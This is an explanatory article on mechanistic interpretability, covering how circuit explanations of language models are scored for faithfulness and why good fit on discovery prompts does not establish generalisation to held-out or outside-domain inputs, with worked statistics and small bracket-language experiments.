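# Held-out generalisation and in-domain fit in mechanistic explanations of language models

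## What is measured when an explanation is tested

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. They produce mechanistic explanations, which are claims about which internal components of a model produce a behaviour and what computation those components carry out. For a language model, the behaviour is usually small, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". In this case, researchers would identify the few components that make the verb agree with "keys".

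Researchers typically find a mechanistic explanation by experimenting on a few hundred or a few thousand similar sentences, and they usually test it on sentences of the same kind. The model accepts any text, so it remains unclear how well the explanation holds beyond those sentences. A score helps answer that question only if readers know what it compares and on which inputs.

### Components and circuits

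Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of GPT-2 and most later language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the *residual stream*. At each token position, the stream is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything the layers so far have added. Attention layers alternate with *MLP layers* (for multilayer perceptron). An attention layer contains several parallel *attention heads*, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer transforms the numbers at each position separately. At the end, the model converts the stream into one number, called a *logit*, for each token in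 its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

Since every component adds its output to the same sum, one can draw the model as a graph. The heads and MLP layers are the nodes, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used often in this literature. A *circuit* is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers claim carries out some task. The best-known circuit, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task known as indirect object identification.

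### Ablation

The obvious way to test a circuit is to *ablate* every component outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative. Researchers use several replacements, which are less interchangeable than they seem.

The simplest replacement for a component's output is zero. Wang and colleagues tried this and got noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant, so zero removes more than the information of interest. They instead used *mean ablation*, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of sentences. This removes information that varies across the set, such as which name is the answer, but keeps information that stays constant, such as the fact that the sentence calls for a name. A third option, *resample ablation*, substitutes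 the component's output from a run on one other input.

Hanna and colleagues write out the third option for edges. They run the model on a clean sentence and on a corrupted partner. Let z(u) be the output of component u in the run under test and z′(u) its output in the corrupted run, and let i equal 1 for an edge inside the circuit and 0 for an edge outside it. Each component v then receives

input to v = sum over edges from u to v of [ i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u) ].

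When every i is 1, this is the intact model run on the clean sentence, and when every i is 0, it is the model run on the corrupted one. A circuit falls between the two, usually close to the second, because it tends to include only a small share of the edges.

The choice of replacement partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this for the name-completion task. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include the components that work out that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information outside the circuit, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. They also rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had scored 87% in the original evaluation. When they ablated edges rather than whole components, at the token positions the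 circuit specifies, the same circuit's median score rose well above 100%.

### The usual workflow

A circuit study starts from a task and a set of prompts that represent it. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the feature that determines the answer. For example, the clean prompt "The keys on the cabinet" is paired with the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet". The researchers choose a metric *m* for how strongly the output favours the clean answer, usually the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one.

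Next, researchers estimate how much each edge matters. Ablating edges one at a time is accurate but slow, so many studies use a gradient-based approximation. A common one is Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which scores all the edges together in a few passes through the model. Researchers average the scores over the prompts and add edges until the circuit recovers enough of the model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) still applies the 85% threshold, both to GPT-2 small and to three more recent models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Finally, researchers interpret the circuit by working out what each remaining part does.

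Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that averaging the edge scores assumes the model handles all the prompts in the same way. This procedure does not check that assumption.

### Two faithfulness scores

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the explanation, run in place of the model, reproduces the model's own behaviour. Write G for the whole model, C for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ for the model with everything ablated. One common score is a plain ratio:

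ratio = m(C) / m(G).

Wang and colleagues' 87% is of this type. GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 on their sentences and the circuit fell short by 0.46. The other common score, which Rai and colleagues use and which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopted for a shared benchmark, first subtracts what the fully ablated model does anyway:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

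An f of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty baseline, and an f of 1 means that it has the same logit difference as the model. The two scores are equal when m(∅) is zero. When the corrupted prompts reverse the right answer, m(∅) is negative, so f is higher than the ratio for a circuit that falls short of the model's logit difference.

Both scores can exceed 1. A score of 1.3 is worse than 1, though people new to the field often read it as better. The circuit is meant to account for what the model does, so a circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the model does is inaccurate. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports an overshoot of this kind, 3.48, for a circuit that handles one type of garden-path sentence (a sentence whose opening invites a misreading), and an undershoot, 0.20, for a circuit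 that handles another type.

Part of the confusion arises because "faithfulness" is used for two different aims. Mueller and colleagues observe that some studies look for the components that help performance, while others look for every component that has an effect, including harmful ones. They therefore split faithfulness into two measures, both computed across a range of circuit sizes. The first is the area under the curve of f, where higher is better. The second is the area between that curve and 1, where zero is best. Only the second penalises a circuit for outperforming the model, and it is the one suited to explanation.

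A faithfulness score of 0.9 means little without its formula, including how it averages over prompts. Suppose that on two hypothetical prompts the model's logit differences are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 0.80, while dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives 1.25. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the first method, and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* uses the second, averaging over pairs. On the name-completion circuit, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages from the second method, with a few prompts scoring in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. Some studies use no ratio. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness as the KL divergence between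 the model's and the circuit's next-token predictions, which is zero for a perfect match.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) notes that even a perfect score shows only how much performance the circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it, since other components may compensate when the circuit is removed. To address this, it adds a second measurement that ablates the circuit itself. This measurement also has limits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found across six tasks and five models that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the circuit for a different task.

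### Discovery set, held-out test, outside-domain test

Every one of these scores is an average over some set of inputs, and three kinds of set give three different measurements.

The *discovery set* is the inputs that the researchers used to find, fit or select the explanation. A score on this set measures *in-domain fit*. Some of the score may be luck, because the search kept whichever edges happened to do well on those inputs.

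A *held-out test* uses inputs that played no part in the search but come from the *declared domain*, meaning the set of inputs over which the researchers state that the explanation holds, or from the process that generated it. Rai and colleagues, for example, set aside 200 test prompts beside the 600 on which they search. The condition "played no part" is stricter than it sounds. In their description of standard practice, researchers pick the smallest circuit that reaches a target score on the held-out set. Prompts that help to fix the size of the circuit have helped to select it, and strictly they belong to the discovery set. (Rai and colleagues' own comparisons avoid the problem by fixing the size at 5% of the edges.)

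An *outside-domain test* uses inputs of a different kind from those used to find the explanation, such as sentences with a new form, longer inputs, or code in another programming language. Passing a held-out test does not predict how an explanation will do on an outside-domain test. In one case from Rai and colleagues, a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on new prompts of that type but 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth item.

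Whether a test is held-out or outside-domain depends on the domain the researchers declared for their explanation. If they declared none, the test can't be classified as either. For example, Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for the name-completion task, with names and objects that appear in none of the public data. This is a fairly good held-out test of a claim about English names in general, but it would be an outside-domain test of a claim about a fixed list of names.

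The *generalisation gap* turns the comparison into a number:

gap = score on the discovery set − score on the comparison set.

The formula appears in Mechanistic Validity's *D09 — Generalization Gap*, part of an online framework for assessing circuit claims. The comparison there is with fresh evaluation conditions, and the gap also includes the effects of changing the search threshold or ablation method. It is cleaner to vary only the inputs and to name the comparison set each time, because a gap to held-out prompts is a different finding from a gap to a new sentence form.

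The following example and its numbers are invented. A circuit for verb agreement has the declared domain "The [noun] on the [noun]", and researchers score it on four sets.

| Invented test set | m(G) | m(∅) | m(C) | Ratio | f | Gap in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: "The keys on the cabinet" | 4.0 | −1.0 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.90 | |
| Held-out: same form, fresh nouns | 4.0 | −1.0 | 3.25 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
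| Outside domain: "The keys that the man lost" | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Outside domain: "The keys on the cabinet by the door of the office" | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | −0.60 |

The gap of 0.05 suggests that the search did not overfit its prompts by much. The gap of 0.60 means that the circuit leaves out most of what the model uses on relative clauses. In the last row, f moves from 0.10 below the ideal to 0.50 above it, so the fit is worse even though the negative gap looks like an improvement. Because the score can exceed 1, the raw values need to be reported alongside the gap.

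### Whether the model generalises and whether the explanation does

In all four rows m(G) is positive, so on average the model still favours the right verb, but the explanation fails in two of them. "Does it generalise?" can mean whether the model still solves the task on new inputs, or whether the explanation still matches the model on those inputs, and either can be true without the other.

| | Explanation still matches the model | Explanation no longer matches |
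|---|---|---|
| **Model still solves the task** | Both favour the right verb, by about the same margin | The model is right, but the circuit alone falls well short of its margin or far exceeds it |
| **Model no longer solves the task** | Both favour the same wrong verb, by about the same margin | The model is wrong, while the circuit alone still picks the right verb |

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, describe a common assumption that a model succeeds at generalising if and only if it has acquired a mechanism implementing a correct algorithm. Across five tasks, they checked whether a model still computed the key variables of a known mechanism on altered inputs. This check predicted whether the model's answers would be correct more accurately than earlier methods did, which gives the assumption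 some support but does not establish an equivalence. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied small models trained on strings of brackets and found that the effect of ablating a head on familiar inputs correlated only weakly with its effect on unfamiliar ones. A causal finding can therefore fail to hold when the inputs change, whether or not the model remains accurate.

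Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) report an example of the upper right cell in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ran the name-completion circuit on reworded prompts that GPT-2 small still mostly got right. The circuit did better than the model, so someone who looked only at the circuit's accuracy would have called the result a success and missed the mismatch between the two.

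An explanation that reproduces the model's mistakes, as in the lower left cell, is a good explanation, even if that seems odd. For example, one of Hanna and colleagues' tasks concerns the tendency of GPT-2 small to continue "The nurse said that" with "she", and a faithful explanation of this behaviour has to reproduce the bias.

Studies seldom cover the lower row, though, because researchers choose tasks that the model does well, and some also filter the prompts. For a task about word categories, Hanna and colleagues dropped every prompt on which GPT-2 small had no clear preference for the right answer. One reason to filter is that f becomes unstable as the model's preference fades, because m(G) approaches m(∅) and the denominator of f approaches zero. f is therefore least reliable as a test of whether the explanation still holds on inputs where the model is unsure. For those inputs, it is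 better to compare m(C) with m(G) directly, or to use a measure without that denominator, such as KL divergence.

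## Why a good fit on one set of inputs does not settle the rest

A circuit can match the model on every prompt used to find it and still fail on others. Part of this risk comes from luck in the search, and it shrinks as researchers test on more prompts of the same kind. The rest remains however many of those prompts they test, because success on one kind of prompt doesn't establish how the circuit behaves on other kinds.

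### Rival explanations that agree on every prompt

Imagine a model that completes Python code, and suppose that every discovery prompt contains exactly one quotation mark, which opens a string. The model always closes the string with a mark of the same type. At least three rules would produce this behaviour:

| Prompt | Copy the first mark | Copy the latest mark | Match the mark still open |
|---|---|---|---|
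| `print("hello` | double | double | double |
| `'a' + "b` | single | double | double |
| `"it's` | double | single | double |

All the discovery prompts are like the first row, where the three rules agree, so ten thousand more of them would not distinguish between the rules. Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well. Only prompts like those in the second and third rows can separate the rules.

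*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a string-closing circuit in a transformer trained on Python code. Most of the transformer's weights are set to zero, which makes its circuits small enough to read. An early MLP layer writes two signals into the residual stream. One marks a token as a quotation mark and the other records which type it is. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to predict the closing mark. "Find the mark and copy its type" fully explains the prediction when the string has one mark in it. If there are two marks of different types, the prediction depends on how the head divides its attention between them, which the summary does not specify.

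In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether interventions inside a model can settle such questions when its outputs cannot. They used networks small enough to list the competing explanations. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of these 85 circuits, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found about 536 on average.

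They also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. They wrote two logical formulas for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could represent each formula's intermediate steps. To check a match, they set an intermediate step to the value it would have on another input, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 distinct matches that passed this test perfectly, including some for each formula. So a strict causal test did not identify a single algorithm, or a single location for a given algorithm.

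XOR has only four possible inputs, to which the researchers added a little noise, so the data cover the whole task. Even so, these explanations give conflicting accounts of what happens inside the network. They may also predict different outputs on other inputs, such as 0.5, because the search never required the 85 circuits to match the network there.

Ambiguity increased with network size in these experiments. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. This gives some reason to hope for less ambiguity in language models, which learn a great many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale needs to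 show why.

Some evidence from language models is more reassuring about whether circuits generalise than about whether they are unique. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits had different edges, but edges found only with one kind of token also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Two circuits can therefore differ in structure and generalise equally well. This undermines the claim that either one is *the* mechanism, but does not show that either will fail on new prompts.

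### Choosing the best of many circuits

Even if the researchers only care about prompts of the same kind, the discovery score overstates how well the circuit fits them, because the researchers chose the circuit for its score. Seldin (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. If enough poor archers try out, one will probably hit the bullseye.

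Suppose that 1,000 candidate circuits each give the same answer as the model on 80% of all prompts of some kind, and that their errors are independent. On a sample of 256 prompts, a typical circuit will score within a few points of 80%, but the best of the 1,000 will score about 88%. Researchers who report that circuit's score will overstate its accuracy by about 8 points, even if they scored every prompt correctly.

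A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how misleading a score can be. Let p be the share of all prompts from some source on which a circuit gives the model's answer, and p̂ the share in a sample of n independent prompts. For a circuit fixed in advance,

probability that |p̂ − p| ≥ ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to d, the risk of error one is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(2/d) / (2n)). For K candidates, give each one a share d/K of the permitted risk. The chance that any of them strays too far is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is d again. (This step is the *union bound*.) With probability at least 1 − d, every candidate's score, including the winner's, is then within

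ε = √( ln(2K/d) / (2n) )

of its true value. Seldin proves the one-sided version, which has K in place of 2K. With n = 256 and d = 0.05, the margin is about 0.08 for a single circuit fixed in advance and about 0.14 for the best of 1,000.

The margin grows slowly with K, which appears inside a logarithm, but K has to count every circuit the search could have returned, not just those the researchers looked at. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so a search that could return any subset of them has 2^32,491 candidates. For n = 256, the margin is then 6.6, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 1.1 million prompts. The true inflation is usually much smaller than this worst case, partly because similar circuits tend to score well by chance on the same prompts, but the bound does not justify trusting the discovery score.

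Splitting the data makes the margin much smaller. Researchers could rank the edges on one set of prompts and use a second set of 256 only to choose among, say, 20 circuit sizes. K is then 20 for the second set, and the margin is 0.11. Testing the chosen circuit on a third set, used for neither the ranking nor the choice of size, brings the margin back to 0.08.

A test set loses this advantage if researchers keep going back to it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, gives an example in which a researcher generates k predictors that guess at random, keeps the ones that beat chance on the test set, and combines them by vote. The vote is still no better than chance on new data, but its error on the test set falls below one half by an amount that grows with √(k/n). In the bound, ln K grows in proportion to k, because k yes-or-no results can lead a researcher to any of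 2^k final circuits. As Seldin stresses, calling the data a test set does not prevent this if anyone has used it to make a choice.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) looked for circuits in a model the size of GPT-2 and moved every test set he had looked at into the development data. A circuit for closing brackets that was right on all 256 development prompts was right on 247 of 256 new ones. The drop of 3.5 percentage points is small, but it refutes any claim that the circuit is always right.

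These margins are for scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give the same answer. They do not apply directly to the faithfulness ratio or to f, which have no upper limit.

### What zero failures still allows

Suppose a circuit that researchers fixed in advance passes all n prompts of a held-out test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. So at 95% confidence, passing all of 512 prompts rules out failure rates above about 0.6%, and passing all of 256 rules out rates above about 1.2%. A circuit that fails on 0.6% of prompts would fail about 6,000 times in a million.

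The 3/n limit is much tighter than the one-sided Hoeffding bound, which allows a failure rate of up to 5.4% after the same 512 successes. But it applies only if the researchers fixed the circuit before testing it. If they picked it from 1,000 candidates because it passed, the limit rises to ln(1,000/0.05)/n, or about 1.9%.

Somani's experiments show why the remaining margin matters. In one round, his circuit for closing quotation marks passed all 256 fresh prompts. In the next round, he selected a circuit again using more data, and it failed on one of 512 prompts. At a failure rate of about 1 in 512, a test of 256 prompts would usually find no failures.

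The calculation also requires two kinds of independence, both of which are conditions of the theorem on held-out data in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). The test points must be independent draws from one distribution, and the test set as a whole must be independent of the training data. For a circuit, the second condition means that the test set must not influence any choice made during the search, including the circuit's size and the ablation method.

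Prompts made from templates can easily break the first condition. Somani found that the 128 rows of his pilot dataset were 16 templates repeated eight times, and he discarded them as evidence of generalisation. If a circuit had no failures on 128 independent prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.3%. With only 16 independent prompts, the bound would be about 17%, and repeating them would not lower it. Filling a template with different names is better than copying it, but a circuit that fails because of the sentence's structure will fail on every version of that sentence. The effective sample size may then be closer to the number of templates than to the number of prompts.

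Even with independent prompts, p is an average over the source. A failure rate of 0.6% could mean that the circuit fails occasionally on all sorts of prompts, or that it always fails on one sentence form that makes up 0.6% of the source.

### Inputs from a different source

None of these results covers prompts from a different source. Seldin assumes throughout that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. As an example of a case that breaks this assumption, Seldin describes a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. Its accuracy could change dramatically, even though both sources are in English.

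If the source only produces prompts with one quotation mark, the rule "copy the first mark" has a true failure rate of zero on that source. A perfect score on a billion of its prompts would not be luck, but the rule could still fail on every prompt with two different marks.

A bound on the failure rate can carry over to new inputs under an assumption that connects them to the old ones. If no prompt is more than c times as likely in the new source as in the old, the failure rate in the new source is at most c times the old rate. With c = 10, the 0.6% bound from 512 results without a failure becomes 6%. This covers a change in proportions, such as a dataset with more plural nouns, but not a sentence form that the old source never produced, because no finite c exists for it.

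The other kind of connecting assumption is that the model handles the new inputs with the same components, used in the same way. This is often plausible, but it is also much of what the researchers hoped to learn from the explanation, so it needs evidence beyond a good score on the old inputs.

### Explanations that contain their discovery set

To run a circuit, researchers need numbers computed from particular prompts, and they reuse those numbers when they test the circuit on new prompts. The results therefore depend partly on the original prompts, even though the circuit diagram looks like a description of the model alone.

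The clearest example is mean ablation, which replaces activations outside the circuit with their averages over a reference set. If every sentence in that set contains one quotation mark, the averages may encode that fact, and the circuit doesn't have to compute it. On a prompt with two marks, the same averages supply false information, so the circuit may fail because of them rather than because of its own edges. Recomputing the averages on the new prompts may restore the score, but it also changes the explanation being tested.

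Some explanations also reduce a component's activity to a few *principal directions*, the combinations of its activation values that vary most across the discovery set. This drops any direction that hardly varies there, even if it carries crucial information on other inputs. The cut-off score for including an edge is also tuned to the discovery prompts.

Components that are idle on the discovery set cause a related problem. A head might act only when a string contains both types of mark. On prompts with only one type, its output is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so swapping the two outputs changes nothing. The gradient-based methods score an edge by multiplying the difference between the sending component's two outputs by a gradient, so every edge leaving the head scores zero. Once the search drops those edges, the head can no longer affect the output, and the circuit's score stays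 the same. This shows only that the head does not matter on these prompts, but readers could easily take a diagram without it to mean that the head does not matter for closing quotation marks.

### Circuit discovery as estimation

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the choice of edges itself as a statistical estimate. An edge's effect depends on the clean prompt x and the corrupted prompt x′. The quantity that researchers want is its mean over the whole population of prompt pairs,

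μ(e) = average of S(e, x, x′) over all pairs,

where S is the change in the output metric when edge e carries its corrupted value. They only have a sample, so they average over that and then apply a cut-off. The circuit is a function of the sample, and another sample could give a different one.

In GPT-2 small, the measured effect of an edge varied considerably from prompt to prompt. With exact interventions, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, averaging over 256 independent prompts gives a standard error of about 6% of the mean. That is precise enough for an edge with a large effect, but not for one close to the cut-off, where a small error decides whether the edge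 is included.

They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement (a *bootstrap*) and repeated the whole search on each to see how much the noise affects the finished circuits. They did this for three tasks and three models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion parameters. They compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, and also recorded how often a circuit's answer differed from the model's.

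| How they varied the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean share of answers that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets from the same general source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than new prompts or new wording did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism may be more stable than the individual edges. Part of the explanation could simply be that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct original prompts, so each search has less information. The averages also cover different sets of tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement.

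The choice of method mattered even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama, on a task that requires completing a year later than the one in the prompt, the circuit found depended on how the search averaged scores and what it substituted for an ablated output. One setting gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, yet their error rates were 0.19 and 0.20, which looks a lot like the XOR result, but in a real language model.

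Not all of this instability is due to underdetermination, which would remain even with unlimited data. Some of it comes from finite samples and rough approximations, and Méloux and colleagues distinguish these two sources. On the other two tasks, the circuits they found in the instruction-tuned Llama disagreed with the model on about 70–80% of inputs. Those circuits were poor explanations, so we can infer little from their instability about how stable a good one would be.

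One tentative proposal is to call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index under resampling is at least 0.8. This threshold is useful for claims about particular edges, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes interchangeable circuits that it can class as unstable even though they work equally well.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) builds stability into the search by running it on many random subsets of the discovery set. The method keeps a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, excludes it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise makes no decision. The paper proves that, with high confidence, adding, removing or replacing up to r examples in the discovery set would not change any decision to keep or exclude a component. Here r is ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(q), rounded down, and q is the probability of deleting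 each example from a subset. With τ = 0.95 and q = 0.9, r is 5.

This guards against a circuit that depends on a few odd examples. It does not guarantee that the circuit matches the model, and it can make the circuit harder to correct for new kinds of input. For example, if the method has confidently excluded the head that handles two types of mark, adding five prompts with both types will not restore it to the circuit.

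### When an extension is justified

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in 1955, and Reynolds (2026) summarises it and applies it to AI evaluation in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Suppose that every emerald examined before some time t has been green. Call an object "grue" if it is green and was examined before t, or is blue and was not. The emeralds seen so far fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colours for the next one. Observations alone do not determine which pattern to *project* (extend to unseen cases). Goodman's answer was to prefer predicates with a long record of successful projection. Reynolds notes that other philosophers rely more on background theory and causal structure, and adds that more test items from the same narrow rule may not distinguish the competing hypotheses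 at all.

Learning theory gives some support for trusting simpler explanations more. In what Seldin calls the Occam's razor bound, one gives each candidate a weight before seeing the data, and candidates with more weight get a smaller margin of error. If simple circuits get most of the weight, a simple circuit has a better guarantee than a complicated one with the same score. This guarantee, too, holds only for inputs from the same source. Simplicity also does not always distinguish between rivals. "Copy the first mark" and "copy the latest mark" are about equally simple, and Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their toy networks.

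Knowledge of the weights is a better reason to extend an explanation, and it puts interpretability researchers in a stronger position than Goodman's observer of emeralds. If they can show from the weights that a head always attends most strongly to the latest mark, they have grounds for predicting what it will do with two marks, even though no discovery prompt had two. But another part of the model, such as a head that was inactive on the discovery prompts, might respond to the second mark and override the first head's output. Researchers would need to rule this out from the weights as well, or run the model on prompts with two marks and see which one it copies.

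## Experiments on small models with known training data

Researchers need to know what a model's training data contained before they can say that an explanation fails outside it. They seldom know this for a large language model, where a prompt that looks unusual may have thousands of near copies in the training text. Small models trained from scratch avoid this problem because the experimenter writes the program that generates the training data. The experimenter can then build a test set from sentence forms that never occurred in that data, and knows the right answer to every input.

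### Bracket languages

Many of these experiments use strings of brackets. A *Dyck language* consists of strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and the pairs nest properly, so `([]{})` belongs to it and `([)]` does not. The *depth* at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Dyck-(20,10) has 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10.

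To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the latest bracket that is still open. After `([]{}` the depth is 1. The latest opening bracket that brought the depth to 1 is `(`, so the next closing bracket must be `)`.

For *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on 200,000 sentences of Dyck-(20,10). The models had two layers, one attention head per layer and 32 numbers per token in the residual stream, which was tiny even when the study first circulated in 2023. The study is now old for this field, but it set out the problem in a form that is easy to check.

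The trained models resembled an algorithm that other researchers had written by hand. The first head attends broadly to all positions so far. If each opening bracket contributes +1 and each closing bracket −1, the average over t positions is the depth divided by t. The first MLP layer turns this into a separate direction for each depth, and the second head uses those directions to find the latest opening bracket at the current depth. The trained models also represented whether the depth is odd or even, which the handwritten algorithm doesn't need.

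### Three simplified copies of one head

An attention head computes two lists of numbers for each position, a *query* and a *key*. Position i's score for position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, and the head converts these scores into attention weights that sum to 1. Researchers often study a simplified version of the queries and keys, such as a plot of their main directions. Friedman and colleagues put the simplified version back into the model and ran this copy to compare it with the original. They simplified the second head in three ways.

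**Projection.** They collected queries and keys from 1,000 training sentences and used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions v₁, v₂, … that account for most of their size. Each score is exactly a sum over all 32 directions,

score(i, j) = sum over m from 1 to 32 of (qᵢ · vₘ)(kⱼ · vₘ),

and the copy keeps only the first few terms.

**Clustering.** They grouped the same queries by similarity, did the same for the keys, and replaced each query or key with the centre of its nearest group. One can then read the head as a list of cases, such as "queries at depth 3 attend to keys at depth 3".

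The **one-hot attention** copy puts all the attention on the highest-scoring position. It requires no data. The change seemed mild because earlier work had found that transformers trained on Dyck languages already put almost all of their final-layer attention on the latest open bracket.

They compared each copy with the original in two ways. One was the share of cases in which both predicted the same closing bracket, counting only brackets at least ten positions from their partners. The other was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two attention patterns. For patterns p and p′ with average a, this is

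JSD = ½ KL(p ‖ a) + ½ KL(p′ ‖ a),

which is zero when the patterns are identical. It can register a change in attention that leaves the prediction alone.

### Underestimates and overestimates

The test sets differed in how far they departed from the training sentences. The *structure* of a sentence is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, regardless of bracket type, so `([])` and `{()}` have the same structure. One set reused structures from training with different bracket types. Others had structures that never occurred in training, and another had sentences nested more deeply than any in training.

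| Test set | Full model | Projected and clustered copies | One-hot copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Perfect or nearly so | Close match | Close match |
| Unseen structures | Almost perfect | Worse match, too many errors | Close match |
| Greater depth | About 75% correct | Worse match, too many errors | Slightly more accurate than the model |

With only four of the 32 directions, the projected copy made the same prediction as the model on nearly 100% of the seen structures. On unseen structures, its predictions differed considerably from the model's, which were still almost all correct. Using the copy to predict the model's behaviour would therefore have underestimated how well the model generalises.

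On unseen structures, the copy tended to attend to a bracket that came too early in the sentence, an even number of positions before the correct one. This suggests that it had kept the distinction between odd and even depths but blurred other differences, such as that between depths 4 and 6. On the deeper sentences, a copy with eight directions often failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original model succeeded.

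One-hot attention produced the opposite error by overestimating the model's accuracy at greater depth. There, the model sometimes gave the correct bracket the highest weight but spread so much attention over other brackets that it still answered wrongly. The one-hot copy attends only to the highest-weighted bracket, so it avoids this mistake. The copy had matched the model on unseen structures, so a match on one kind of unfamiliar input did not carry over to another.

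The study's appendix changes how the first of these results should be read. Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sentences from the training distribution, and nearly all had unseen structures. Two long random sentences almost never share a structure, because 15 pairs of brackets of one type can be arranged in about 9.7 million ways, compared with 42 for five pairs. Results on the fresh sentences were almost identical to those on the unseen structures longer than 32 tokens, so these long structures amount to a held-out test, and the copies already fall short on it. The near-perfect match comes from the seen structures, which were unusually easy and much shorter, with at most 30 tokens. Only the deeper sentences clearly lie outside the training domain.

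### Computer code

The same researchers then trained larger models, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. None of these functions nested brackets more than three deep. The test sets contained new Java functions, Java functions with deeper nesting, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

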